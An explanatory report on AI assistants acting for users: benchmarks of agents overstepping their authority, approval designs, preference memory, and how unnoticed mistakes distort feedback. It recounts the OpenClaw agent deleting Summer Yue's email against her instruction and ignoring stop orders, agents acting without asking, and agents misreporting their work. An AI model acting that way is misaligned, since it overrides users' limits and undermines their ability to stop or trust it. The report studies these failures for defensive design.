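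Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This overstates the risk in everyday use, because every task in the benchmark is based on a case in which an agent overstepped, and many ordinary tasks give an agent no similar reason to do so. But the benchmark also misses any unauthorised actions beyond those its designers listed for each task.

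The boundary can be unclear. In one task, a user asks the agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent. The agent also sends the venue, city and ticket tier, with a short memo. A human annotator considered the additions unauthorised, but the AI judge didn't. Under section 2.02, the venue and city seem incidental to telling a booking agent about a show, but the ticket tier is more doubtful.

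The simulated user had one great advantage over a real one, which was that it refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Real people are more accommodating. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed the decisions of 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an assistant through a scripted day. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them.

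The participants used one of three designs:

- In the *approval* design, they allowed or denied every action.
- In the *automated review* design, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to them, including all seven overreaches.
- In the *rules* design, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

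People's own rules protected them least. After statistical adjustment, the rules design blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action and 14.5 points less than automated review, though the latter difference was not reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

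Participants left most decisions until the assistant asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under these rules, participants approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 ran automatically. The table shows how often participants approved each overreach when asked.

| Overreaching action | Approval | Automated review | Rules |
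|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
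| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column could be misleading, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see the requests it covered, which left the more permissive participants to answer. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if the rules group had denied every overreach that its rules handled automatically, it would still have approved 133 of the 245 it faced, or 54 percent, compared with 40 percent in the approval group.

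Yan can't say why the participants approved so many. Having written rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this. People chose "ask" partly because the categories were broad. A ban on spending, for example, would also have blocked the airport ride. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for reading private information, which no task required. That was reasonable, since they didn't know in advance what the day's tasks would be.

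An approved overreach isn't necessarily a mistake. In legal terms, someone who agrees to the travel insurance has extended the assistant's authority to cover it, and they may be glad to have it. Yan measured whether actions went beyond the original tasks, not whether people regretted them. However, some participants did act against their earlier views. Participants received 56 requests to allow a kind of action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

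Writing rules reduced requests per person from 18 to about 11. It didn't reliably save time, because participants had to set up the rules first, but it could save more time over weeks of use.

### What current assistants hold for approval

Commercial assistants combine fixed approval steps with settings that users can change. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, describes the arrangement in Claude Duet:

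| Treatment | Actions |
|---|---|
| Needs approval | Sending potentially sensitive messages, making payments, deleting information |
| Needs approval every time | Certain actions, including payments and creating accounts |
| Needs explicit consent, which an instruction can supply | Sharing health details, financial details and other private information |
| Forbidden even with approval | Accessing someone else's account, trading securities, moving money between bank accounts |
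| Never shared, even on request | Passwords and other credentials, full card and bank account numbers, government identification numbers |

The same rules apply to tasks that run in the background. An approval request shows the action, its content and its destination, including any recipients. A separate automated check assesses whether each action matches the user's intent. Both run outside the model that performs the task, so instructions hidden in a web page can't supply the user's answer.

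Anthropic's product page illustrates this with a café owner who needs a health permit. Duet fills in the county's form but waits for approval before paying the $640 fee. Later the owner tells it to send a slide deck to an investor. Duet drafts the email and asks again before sending it. The owner had already authorised the email, so the extra step is a chance to check the wording, the address and the attached link.

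Duet would have held Emily's deletions for approval. Pogorelec's list doesn't mention archiving, so the assistant that archived 40 paid newsletters might not have had to ask. The work assistant in Mistral's *Safety and approvals* has a broader rule. It needs approval to create, modify, send, post or delete anything in an outside system. Moving a message out of the inbox probably counts as modifying something.

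Other products let users decide how much to approve. 9to5Google reports that people who connect Claude to Gmail can choose whether it needs approval before it sends a reply. When Claude works in a browser, Anthropic lets users approve actions by hand, rely on automated checks, or skip approvals. On certain websites, however, Claude needs approval for every action.

### The case for and against fixed approval steps

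Fixed steps protect people who can't foresee what an assistant will try to do. Yan's participants had to make rules about "spending money" before they knew whether that meant an airport ride or a lounge pass. With an approval request, the user decides on a specific purchase, with a known price and seller. The company can also base the steps on many users' mishaps, so that each user doesn't have to learn from their own.

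These steps also don't rely on the assistant to judge its own authority, which AuthorizationBench suggests it does poorly. An instruction in ordinary language offers less protection. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her email anyway.

Compared with this, fixed steps have the same faults as the header rule. Holding every payment is over-inclusive, because it applies to a familiar $4 renewal as well as an unexpected $640 fee. Holding deletions but not archiving is under-inclusive if the user never looks in the archive. Like other rules, fixed steps can be defended as predictable, and this defence is probably strongest for irreversible actions.

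Approval also takes attention. In the invented inbox, if each request burdens the user by 2 units, approving 1,000 removals one by one would cost 2,000 units a month, over twice the 960 from leaving all the mail where it is. A single request for the whole batch would cost only 2 units, but the user would then have to spot the newsletters in the list. If they spot each of the 40 issues with probability *r*, and the assistant spares the ones they spot, the expected cost is:

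2 + 1,200(1 − *r*)

This is better than leaving everything when *r* is above about 20 percent. The rule that spares every sender the user has paid costs 200 a month, and the user would have to spot about 84 percent of the issues to beat it. Few people would read a list of 1,000 messages that carefully every month.

Pogorelec quotes Anthropic's warning that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", which the company calls *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of requests. Careful users would also approve about that many if nearly all the requests were legitimate, since people in Yan's approval group approved 94 percent of the actions their tasks required. The 93 percent figure alone therefore doesn't show that users have stopped paying attention.

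Yan's results don't show fatigue either. The approval group answered the most requests, 18 each, and approved the smallest share of the overreaches. But sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, and no real money or messages were at stake. Someone who has approved the same assistant's payments for six months may behave very differently.

Automated review can reduce how often a system asks for permission. In Yan's study, it cut requests from 18 to 10 and approved no overreaches itself, although it was tested on only one set of 18 scripted actions. The people who received the remaining requests then approved nearly half of the overreaches. Filtering requests therefore protects users only if they are willing to refuse the ones that still reach them.

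Yan suggests letting approvals turn into narrower rules. After a user has approved several messages to the same person, the assistant could propose allowing messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. The user's permissions would become more specific without the user having to foresee every case. Yan also suggests that actions that are easy to reverse start with a short countdown, so the user can cancel them beforehand or undo them later. A countdown would suit archiving, but only if the user is watching the screen, and people use these assistants largely to avoid doing that.

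## Recording a person's preferences

A user's answer saves effort later only if the assistant remembers it. A *preference record* is a stored statement of what a user wants that the assistant consults in later tasks. It is usually much shorter than the conversation it came from, so the assistant has to decide what to leave out.

### Two records of the same conversation

Suppose the owner of the invented inbox comes back from a week away, scrolls past 20 advertisements and tells the assistant, "I'm sick of these newsletters. They bury everything I need to answer. Clear out the marketing mail." The assistant stores one sentence, "User dislikes newsletters."

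That sentence leaves out the occasion, a holiday backlog in which every message on the screen came from a shop, and the reason, that advertising was hiding mail the user had to answer. It sets no scope, so it covers advertisements, paid issues and even a school newsletter the user wants help writing. It also reads like a settled fact, although it rests on one irritated remark. If the assistant has only this sentence next month, it will archive the 40 paid issues, doing 1,200 units of harm.

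A fuller record of the same conversation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preference | Archive advertising without asking; don't delete it or unsubscribe |
| Scope | Bulk mail sent to the user's personal address |
| Reason | Advertising buries messages that need an answer |
| Source | Stated by the user after a week away, while looking at 20 advertisements |
| Date | May 4, 2026; confirmed June 1 |
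| Known exceptions | The weekday newsletter and four weeklies the user pays for (inferred from receipts, confirmed June 1) |
| Not settled | A fifth weekly, which the user hopes to read but never opens |

Recording the source of a preference is particularly useful when the assistant rereads its own notes, because otherwise it can't tell whether the user stated the preference or the assistant guessed it in an earlier session. A note about a guess should also include its probability, as in "Probably doesn't want this newsletter, about 68 percent, inferred from ten unopened issues".

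The fuller record takes longer to write and read, and it has more places for mistakes. If the user hasn't given a reason, the assistant should leave the reason blank or label it as a guess, since a wrong reason would mislead the assistant about every case the record doesn't mention.

### How current assistants store preferences

Today's assistants combine several kinds of record, including instructions that the user writes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions as direct guidance about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of an instruction for Gemini.

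Models also write memories themselves. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation, so a user who mentions that a deadline has moved doesn't have to add "remember this". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads a file of the user's instructions and keeps its own notes on the user's corrections and preferences. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes into each session.

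A third method is to summarise past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT's original saved memories, introduced in 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember" and tended to go out of date. Since 2025, a background process has used many conversations to keep an overall picture of the user up to date. It can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

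Finally, an assistant can keep the original material and search it when needed. Claude can search past chats, and Gemini can search a user's email and photos if the user connects them. Venkatachary (2026) notes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that one person's email and photos often far exceed what Gemini can read at once, so the software has to select which parts to give it.

Anthropic has recently moved from a summary of past chats, updated every 24 hours, to separate topics, while OpenAI has moved the other way, from a list of separate memories towards a summary that it keeps rewriting. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a ChatGPT user objects to OpenAI's change because they had been using the list as "a lightweight configuration layer". A summary that updates itself suits a user whose circumstances change, but not one who chose the wording of an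 instruction carefully.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that remembering a preference is easier than following it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that the system's score for recalling facts rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, while its score for following preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent.

An assistant has to write a record, retrieve it for a later task, apply it and revise it when the user changes. A different fault is typical of each step:

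| Step | Typical fault | Example in the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Recording more than the user said, or losing a condition | "User dislikes newsletters" |
| Retrieving | Leaving the relevant record in storage | Archiving a paid issue without looking up the exception |
| Applying | Using a preference where it doesn't belong | Hiding shop emails when the user has asked for help finding a coat |
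| Revising | Keeping a preference the user has abandoned | Archiving a newsletter the user has started reading again |

### Writing more than the evidence supports

*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests what models add to the few facts they have about a user. Its benchmark has six writing tasks and 150 invented people, only some of whom fit stereotypes. A judge model classifies what the tested model wrote about each person as grounded in the facts, reasonable, stereotyped or fabricated. In one illustration, a model given three facts about someone makes several claims that none of those facts supports. If an assistant saves such claims, it may later treat them as facts, which the paper calls "silent memory pollution".

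Purchases and photos can also mislead an assistant. Venkatachary describes a user who buys heavy metal concert tickets for a brother's birthday and then gets suggestions for similar concerts nearby, and another who gets a recommendation for the sequel to a book they returned the day after buying it. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course, who doesn't love golf but loves the son who plays it. A record that said "Enjoys golf (inferred from photos)" would still be wrong, but an assistant could see from the noted source that it was a weak basis for buying golf clubs.

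### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

An assistant can also lose part of an instruction when it shortens a conversation. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave this explanation for the incident mentioned earlier, which she described on X in February 2026. She had been testing an agent called OpenClaw, and Fortune (2026) reports that the workflow had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

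She then connected the agent to her real inbox and told it to check this one too and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting messages anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and a comment in its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced her account on his blog and described her screenshots.

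Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone. She ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, and Fortune reports her entire inbox.

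News outlets repeated Yue's own explanation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session approaches that limit, the software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, a step called *compaction*. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. If she is right, the shortened text kept the job of clearing out old mail but dropped the condition that she had to approve it first. Her test inbox was too small to reveal the problem.

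Her account is plausible, and she could see the session, but it is one user's diagnosis. The loss of her instruction could explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored the messages she sent during the deletions telling it to stop. The agent may have been running commands in a loop and not reading new messages until the loop ended.

3DTested reports that the agent afterwards edited its MEMORY.md file, whose contents survive compaction. An instruction in such a file is safer than one in a long conversation, but the model can still fail to follow it. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code treats memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", and recommends blocking actions with separate software that checks each one first. A preference record could hold Yue's views about which mail to archive, but her condition about waiting needed a control outside the model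 because it limited what the agent was permitted to do.

### Preferences that stay in storage

Two benchmarks from 2025, PrefEval and PersonaMem, test whether models use what a person told them earlier. According to *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), PrefEval covers both stated and implied preferences, using multiple-choice questions and written answers, while PersonaMem follows user profiles that change over time.

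*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests seven models at five points in long conversations, with five types of constraint, and distinguishes recalling a constraint from obeying it. The models didn't generally forget everything they had been told. They were somewhat more likely to break a rule about the exact form of an answer than one about its meaning.

An assistant used for months has to find a user's preferences among its records. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with four simulated users over 99 sessions each, representing four months of work and private life. They modelled the users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, and changed the names so that the assistant couldn't guess preferences from the shows. Each user had 14 kinds of preference about how the assistant should behave, such as whether it should contact them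 unprompted. The users never said which setting they wanted, but reacted when the assistant got it wrong.

The table shows average results across four language models. The third column covers only preferences that differ between work and private life, and the fourth covers only those that changed.

| Memory | Right setting chosen | Right in both work and private life | Right before and after a change |
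|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| One text file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Search over extracted notes (Mem0) | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| Search over extracted notes (MemOS) | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Told the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would get 45.2 percent of settings right, so the three search systems added almost nothing. The researchers examined a sample of the context the assistant had when it made these choices. An applicable preference appeared in 7 of 334 cases with search and in 60 of 111 with the text file.

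In the cases the researchers traced, the search systems had stored the preference but failed to retrieve it. One user had objected when the assistant sent an unprompted reminder at work. When a similar decision came up, the search over raw messages returned the old reminder but not the objection. These systems look for stored text that resembles the current message, and a complaint about being interrupted rarely resembles the next task.

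Search works better when a preference concerns the subject of the request. A question about dinner, for example, is quite similar to "I'm vegetarian." In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026), models given 8,000 characters of retrieved text did at least as well on four of six types of preference as models given the full history.

The text file avoids the search problem because the assistant reads all of it, but this works only while the file stays short. Someone also has to keep it up to date. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a simulated user who stopped liking spicy food and pork. A system that maintained a summary of her preferences crossed out the old tastes and added new ones. Over her 20 tasks, it outscored a search system by 0.18, mainly because the search system didn't retrieve preferences it had stored. This result comes from one user, chosen to illustrate the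 difference between the systems.

### Preferences applied in the wrong place

The text file did worse than no memory at all when a user's preferences differed between work and private life. In 26.9 percent of these work and private pairs, the assistant applied the setting that was right for one context to the other. There were only 18 such pairs, though each model attempted them three times.

In one case, a user asked the assistant during a personal session to deal with one task at a time, and the assistant filed this under a general heading. When the user corrected it at work, it recorded only an exception for closely related items. The user wanted it to organise several topics together at work, but three of the four models chose one at a time on every attempt. Noting the preference's scope, such as "personal tasks only", might have prevented this.

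Lu and colleagues tested for the same fault without requiring retrieval. They wrote 1,227 pairs of situations around 45 preferences. The two situations in each pair share a request and a stored preference that is still true, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. Eight models first chose among four prepared replies and then wrote their own. The table shows four of the models.

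| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The two tests use different scoring, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Even so, models that had chosen suitable replies to both halves of a pair usually used the preference in both when they wrote their own answers.

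In one pair, a visitor to a market wants advice on what to drink, and their stored preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. In the second situation, they have only enough credit for coffee from a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the prepared reply that recommended ordinary coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, though someone that particular about coffee might welcome the advice. They also count implicit reliance on a preference as use, which makes the last column stricter than it looks.

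Checking whether a record is relevant wouldn't solve the problem. When a classifier was given only the preference and the request, it recommended using the preference in both situations in 99.4 percent of pairs. A stricter prompt, with a warning that a true preference may not apply, raised GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with suitable written answers from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. But in the multiple-choice test, the prompt also made seven of the eight models use preferences less often where they did apply.

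Sometimes a stored preference intrudes on an unrelated request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who likes a lively home full of people and asks for help with a moody cat. Words linked to that preference were very unlikely to appear in the reply when it wasn't in the model's memory, and much more likely when it was. The paper attributes this to language models' tendency to reuse whatever is already in their context. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that users can find such details distracting or intrusive, and proposes learning from people's judgements of how a reply should use memory.

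### Preferences the user has abandoned

An outdated record of a user's preferences can be worse than no record. *TEPA* (2026) tested agents whose stored profile of a user became wrong, while new feedback showed what the user now wanted. After the preferences had fully reversed, an agent that only added memories succeeded in 13.8 percent of cases, compared with 83.7 percent for an agent with no memory. Letting the newest entry override older ones raised the success rate to 68.6 percent over the whole test, still lower than with no memory. The paper's own method, which also withdraws old preferences, did about as well as the agent with no memory.

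This test favours agents without memory, since the new feedback already contained the information they needed. But it shows that adding a correct record isn't enough if the old one stays active. An outdated preference is still about the right subject, so a search system keeps finding it.

*STALE* (2026) describes a user who had moved from Seattle to Austin. The model answered correctly when asked whether the user still lived in Seattle. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it began with advice about Seattle, because the search ranked the old memory first and the best Austin memory tenth. The system had stored the move but didn't use it to question the request.

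Users can also ask an assistant to forget a preference. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, retrieved text did clearly worse than the full history only on questions involving these requests, by 16.7 percentage points, or five of 30 questions. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that the search may find the old preference but miss the request to forget it.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) scores whether an answer uses a new preference separately from whether an old one influences it. A generic answer that uses neither fails the first measure but passes the second. This distinction is useful when managing an inbox, where leaving a message alone usually does less harm than archiving it because of an outdated preference.

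A date helps an assistant judge when a record needs checking. Suppose a user says they don't want a certain newsletter, which leaves a 1 percent chance that they do, and each month there is a 1 percent chance that someone who didn't want it changes their mind. After *n* months, the probability that the user wants it is:

1 − 0.99^(*n* + 1)

After three months this is about 3.9 percent, above the 3.2 percent limit for archiving when a lost issue does 30 units of harm. The assistant should then ask again or leave the next issue in the inbox. If the user can easily recover a lost issue, so that losing one does only 3 units of harm, the assistant can rely on the record for 27 months. The user is probably far less likely to change their mind about shoe advertisements in any given month, so those records could last for years.

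### Records the user can read and records they can't

An assistant can also store preferences as numbers instead of text. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) describes a user's preferred style with five values, for tone, length, emotion, density and formality. It tracks each value with one average for recent conversations and another for long-term trends, and treats a gap between them as a sign that the preference has changed. A developer could also train a model on a user's history. The user's preferences would then exist only as small changes to the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

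Numbers work well for preferences that vary by degree, such as how formal an email should be, and the user doesn't have to put those preferences into words. But different histories can produce the same number. Suppose a profile scores interest in a newsletter from 0 to 1 and moves the score a tenth of the way towards each new observation. If a devoted reader leaves ten issues unopened during a busy month, the score falls from 1 to about 0.35. Someone who has always read about one issue in three would have a similar score. A written sentence can record that the month was busy, and it can also state an exception to a preference.

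Preferences stored in a model's weights are hard to override. Li and colleagues found evidence of this in habits that models had acquired in ordinary training. When told exactly which setting a user wanted, a model nearly always chose it but didn't always follow it. For five settings, including brief replies and hidden reasoning, only 60 percent of its replies followed the setting well, compared with 95 percent for the other settings. One model chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. A written record of a user's preferences may therefore have little effect when it conflicts with a habit in the weights.

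Text records take more effort if users have to write or check them. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when they had to write rules in advance, so many users may not write detailed preferences either. But the reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week* preferred written instructions because these let them choose what the assistant knew. With its automatic memory on, they had worded requests carefully to keep it from bringing up old details. As a compromise, the assistant can draft each record and the user can correct it.

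Recording the reason for a preference makes the record more useful, but it can also reveal more about the user. "Avoids gluten" reveals less than a note of the illness behind it, and the illness may be what the user least wants stored. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude remembers only if the user turns on memory for sensitive topics. On workplace accounts, administrators can export the contents of Claude's memory.

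Hidden profiles have the same privacy problem, because a number or a set of weights can encode an illness without naming it. Text records can also be used to train models. Google doesn't train Gemini directly on a user's inbox, but Venkatachary says it trains on some of the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to answer requests. Google says it first filters or obscures personal data. Deleting a record wouldn't by itself remove what a model had already learned from it.

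Text records are the easiest for users to correct, because they can find the wrong sentence and change it, but they may have to look in several places. Deleting a conversation with Claude does not delete the memories that came from it. To remove something from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete a saved memory, the original chat and any connected file that repeats it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" deletes none of these.

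The text that users can see may also be incomplete. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. A user could correct every sentence in the summary and still get answers based on information it omits.

A numerical profile is therefore easier to justify for style than for deciding which mail to keep. The user can see when it makes a draft email too formal, but if it scores a newsletter too low, the assistant may archive every issue without the user ever noticing.

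## Learning from corrections when many mistakes go unseen

A user can correct only the mistakes they find. If an assistant leaves an advertisement in the inbox, the user sees it and can object, but if the assistant archives a paid newsletter, the user doesn't see it and may not know to object. An assistant that learns only from complaints therefore gets more information about its minor mistakes than about its serious ones.

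Suppose the assistant archives all 1,000 bulk messages in a month, including the 40 paid issues, and the user notices 5 percent of the mistakes. The assistant receives two complaints. Its apparent error rate is 0.2 percent, but its true rate is 4 percent, because:

complaints = messages × true error rate × share of mistakes noticed

The assistant knows how many messages it archived and how many complaints it received, but not its error rate or the share of mistakes the user notices. Two complaints would also fit an error rate of 0.2 percent with a user who notices every mistake, or an error rate of 20 percent with a user who notices one mistake in a hundred.

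Silence about a particular message is also weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, silence lowers the chance that archiving the message was a mistake from 4 percent to 3.8 percent. If the user noticed 90 percent of mistakes, silence would lower it to 0.4 percent. Even a month without complaints proves little, because a user with a 5 percent chance of noticing each mistake would miss all 40 in about one month in eight.

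Computer scientists call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*, because you find out whether an apple is good only if you taste it. In an example from *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), users can report spam that reaches the inbox, but the spam filter may get no feedback on mail it diverts. According to *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, this missing feedback can severely impair standard methods that learn from their mistakes.

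*More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to Virus Bulletin's website, in which 52 percent regularly looked through their spam folder for legitimate mail filtered by mistake and 12 percent never did. Visitors to a computer security site are probably more careful than most people.

In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor and Fingal (2007) note that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders, and take this as a sign that Google's filter was precise. They may have been right if people stopped checking after finding no legitimate mail there. But users who had never looked would not have known about any mistakes, so their silence would not show that the filter was precise.

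Mistakes can pass without comment even when users see the result. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model flagged failures in 62,557, and in 79 percent of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many users sent only one message, so they had no later turn in which to complain. In longer conversations, the share was 50 percent.

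A serious mistake can also spread when nobody corrects it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a login check, written by a coding agent from the company Lovable, that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the fault reached more than 170 apps.

### What a random review finds

An assistant can estimate its true error rate by showing the user a random sample of what it archived. If 4 percent of the archived messages are mistakes, the chance that a sample of 50 includes at least one is about:

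1 − 0.96^50 = 0.87

On average the sample contains two mistakes, matching the number of complaints in the month. But the user has examined all 50 messages in the sample, so two mistakes imply an error rate of 4 percent, not 0.2 percent. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 14 percent.

Mistakes may still be occurring even if a sample contains none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a rule for complications they haven't yet seen. If there are none in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval. If the user finds no mistakes in 50 messages, the error rate could therefore be as high as 6 percent, or 60 lost issues a month. The user would need to find no mistakes in about 93 messages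 to lower that limit to 3.2 percent, the rate above which archiving everything is worse than leaving everything.

The user can also use the review to find newsletters to restore. It has about a two in three chance of including an issue of the weekday newsletter, but only about a one in five chance of including any given weekly. If the assistant instead showed one message from each of a different 50 senders each month, it would cover all of the roughly 225 senders in five months.

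Another option is to put one message from each archived sender back in the inbox. With 220 marketing senders, this would carry a one-time penalty of 220 units, and all five paid newsletters would appear where the user normally looks. The penalty for losing the 40 issues is larger, at 1,200 units every month.

These calculations assume that the user recognises a mistake on sight. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained faults that passed the visible checks. The participants fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. If inbox users recognised mistakes at the same rate, a user reviewing 50 messages would find at least one mistake only about 55 percent of the time. But recognising a newsletter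 you pay for should be easier than finding a fault in code.

Participants found half of the hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault, they found one of 11. The groups were small, and detection did not improve overall after visible failures, so any increase in vigilance may be brief. Still, it may help for an assistant to offer a review just after the user has found a mistake.

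### Summaries and delayed deletion

Methods other than random review can also expose mistakes. The table compares three methods for the invented inbox, counting each glance at a line in a list as a burden of 0.1 units on the user.

| Method | What it reveals | What it costs each month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of 50 messages | An estimate of the error rate, and some newsletters to restore | 5 units | Often misses a weekly |
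| Daily summary of everything archived | Every mistake, if the user reads the whole list and recognises them | 100 units | The user may stop reading it |
| Deletion after a delay | Nothing by itself, but the user has longer to find mistakes | Little attention, but the mail stays stored for longer | The user may not look before the deadline |

A daily summary would list about 33 messages. A user who read it could find all five newsletters within a week or so, which is unlikely with any single random review. But once the user stops reading it, the assistant can again learn almost nothing from silence. The assistant should at least record whether the user opened the summary, so that it doesn't count an unread list as approval.

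Delayed deletion matters only if the user wants old mail removed for good. If the user has a 5 percent chance each month of finding any given mistake, a three-month delay would let them find about 14 percent of the mistakes, and the assistant would still delete 34 of the 40 issues. The delay is more useful when combined with a review, so that the assistant deletes a sender's mail only after the user has seen that sender in a list.

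### What users report about agents

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined the failures that people do notice. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. They found 6,623 cases and sorted them into 23 categories.

Acting on something consequential without asking made up 4.2 percent of the instances, and asking needlessly made up 1.2 percent. Mittal and colleagues warn that the posts don't measure prevalence, because people are more likely to post about unusual, frustrating or costly experiences. A needless question is rarely worth a post, and nobody can post about an action they never discovered, so we can't conclude from these figures that the first mistake is more than three times as common as the second. The percentages are also shares of reported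 failures, not of all delegated tasks.

The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five of the categories. How often a category appeared on Reddit hardly correlated with how many participants had experienced it. Participants' unprompted memories were no better a guide. Of the 16 people who read about agents being excessively flattering or apologetic, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 participants had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. A developer who asks users what went wrong last month would probably also get an incomplete list.

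Participants tended to rate the failures they considered more severe as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. They rated acting without asking as both severe and hard to notice, which fits the inbox example. But these ratings are opinions about scenarios, with only 14 to 17 people rating each category, so they don't show how often users miss such failures.

Another 10.3 percent of the Reddit instances involved agents misreporting what they had done. A daily summary should therefore come from the mail program's log, because an assistant that archived a message by mistake might also omit it from a summary it wrote itself. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend giving users evidence from the system, such as screenshots, so they don't have to rely on the agent's report.

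### How far to apply a correction

Suppose the user does find a mistake and moves one issue of an economics weekly back to the inbox. They might want only that issue, everything from that sender, all their paid subscriptions, or all mail about economics.

| What the user may want | Later evidence for it | What the assistant should keep in the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| That issue | The user looked up one article and ignores later issues | One message |
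| That sender | The user reads later issues but archives other paid newsletters | Four issues a month |
| All paid subscriptions | The user also moves back a paid gardening newsletter | All 40 issues a month |
| All mail about economics | The user also moves back a free market commentary | The weekly and any free mail on the subject |

The correction fits all four possibilities, so at first the assistant has to rely on its prior. Suppose this gives them probabilities of 20, 35, 35 and 10 percent. The user then moves back the gardening newsletter. If that is ten times as likely when they want all their paid subscriptions as under any other possibility, the probability that they do rises from 35 to about 84 percent. If the user had left a free commentary on the markets in the archive, this would have been little evidence against the last possibility, because they may not have seen it.

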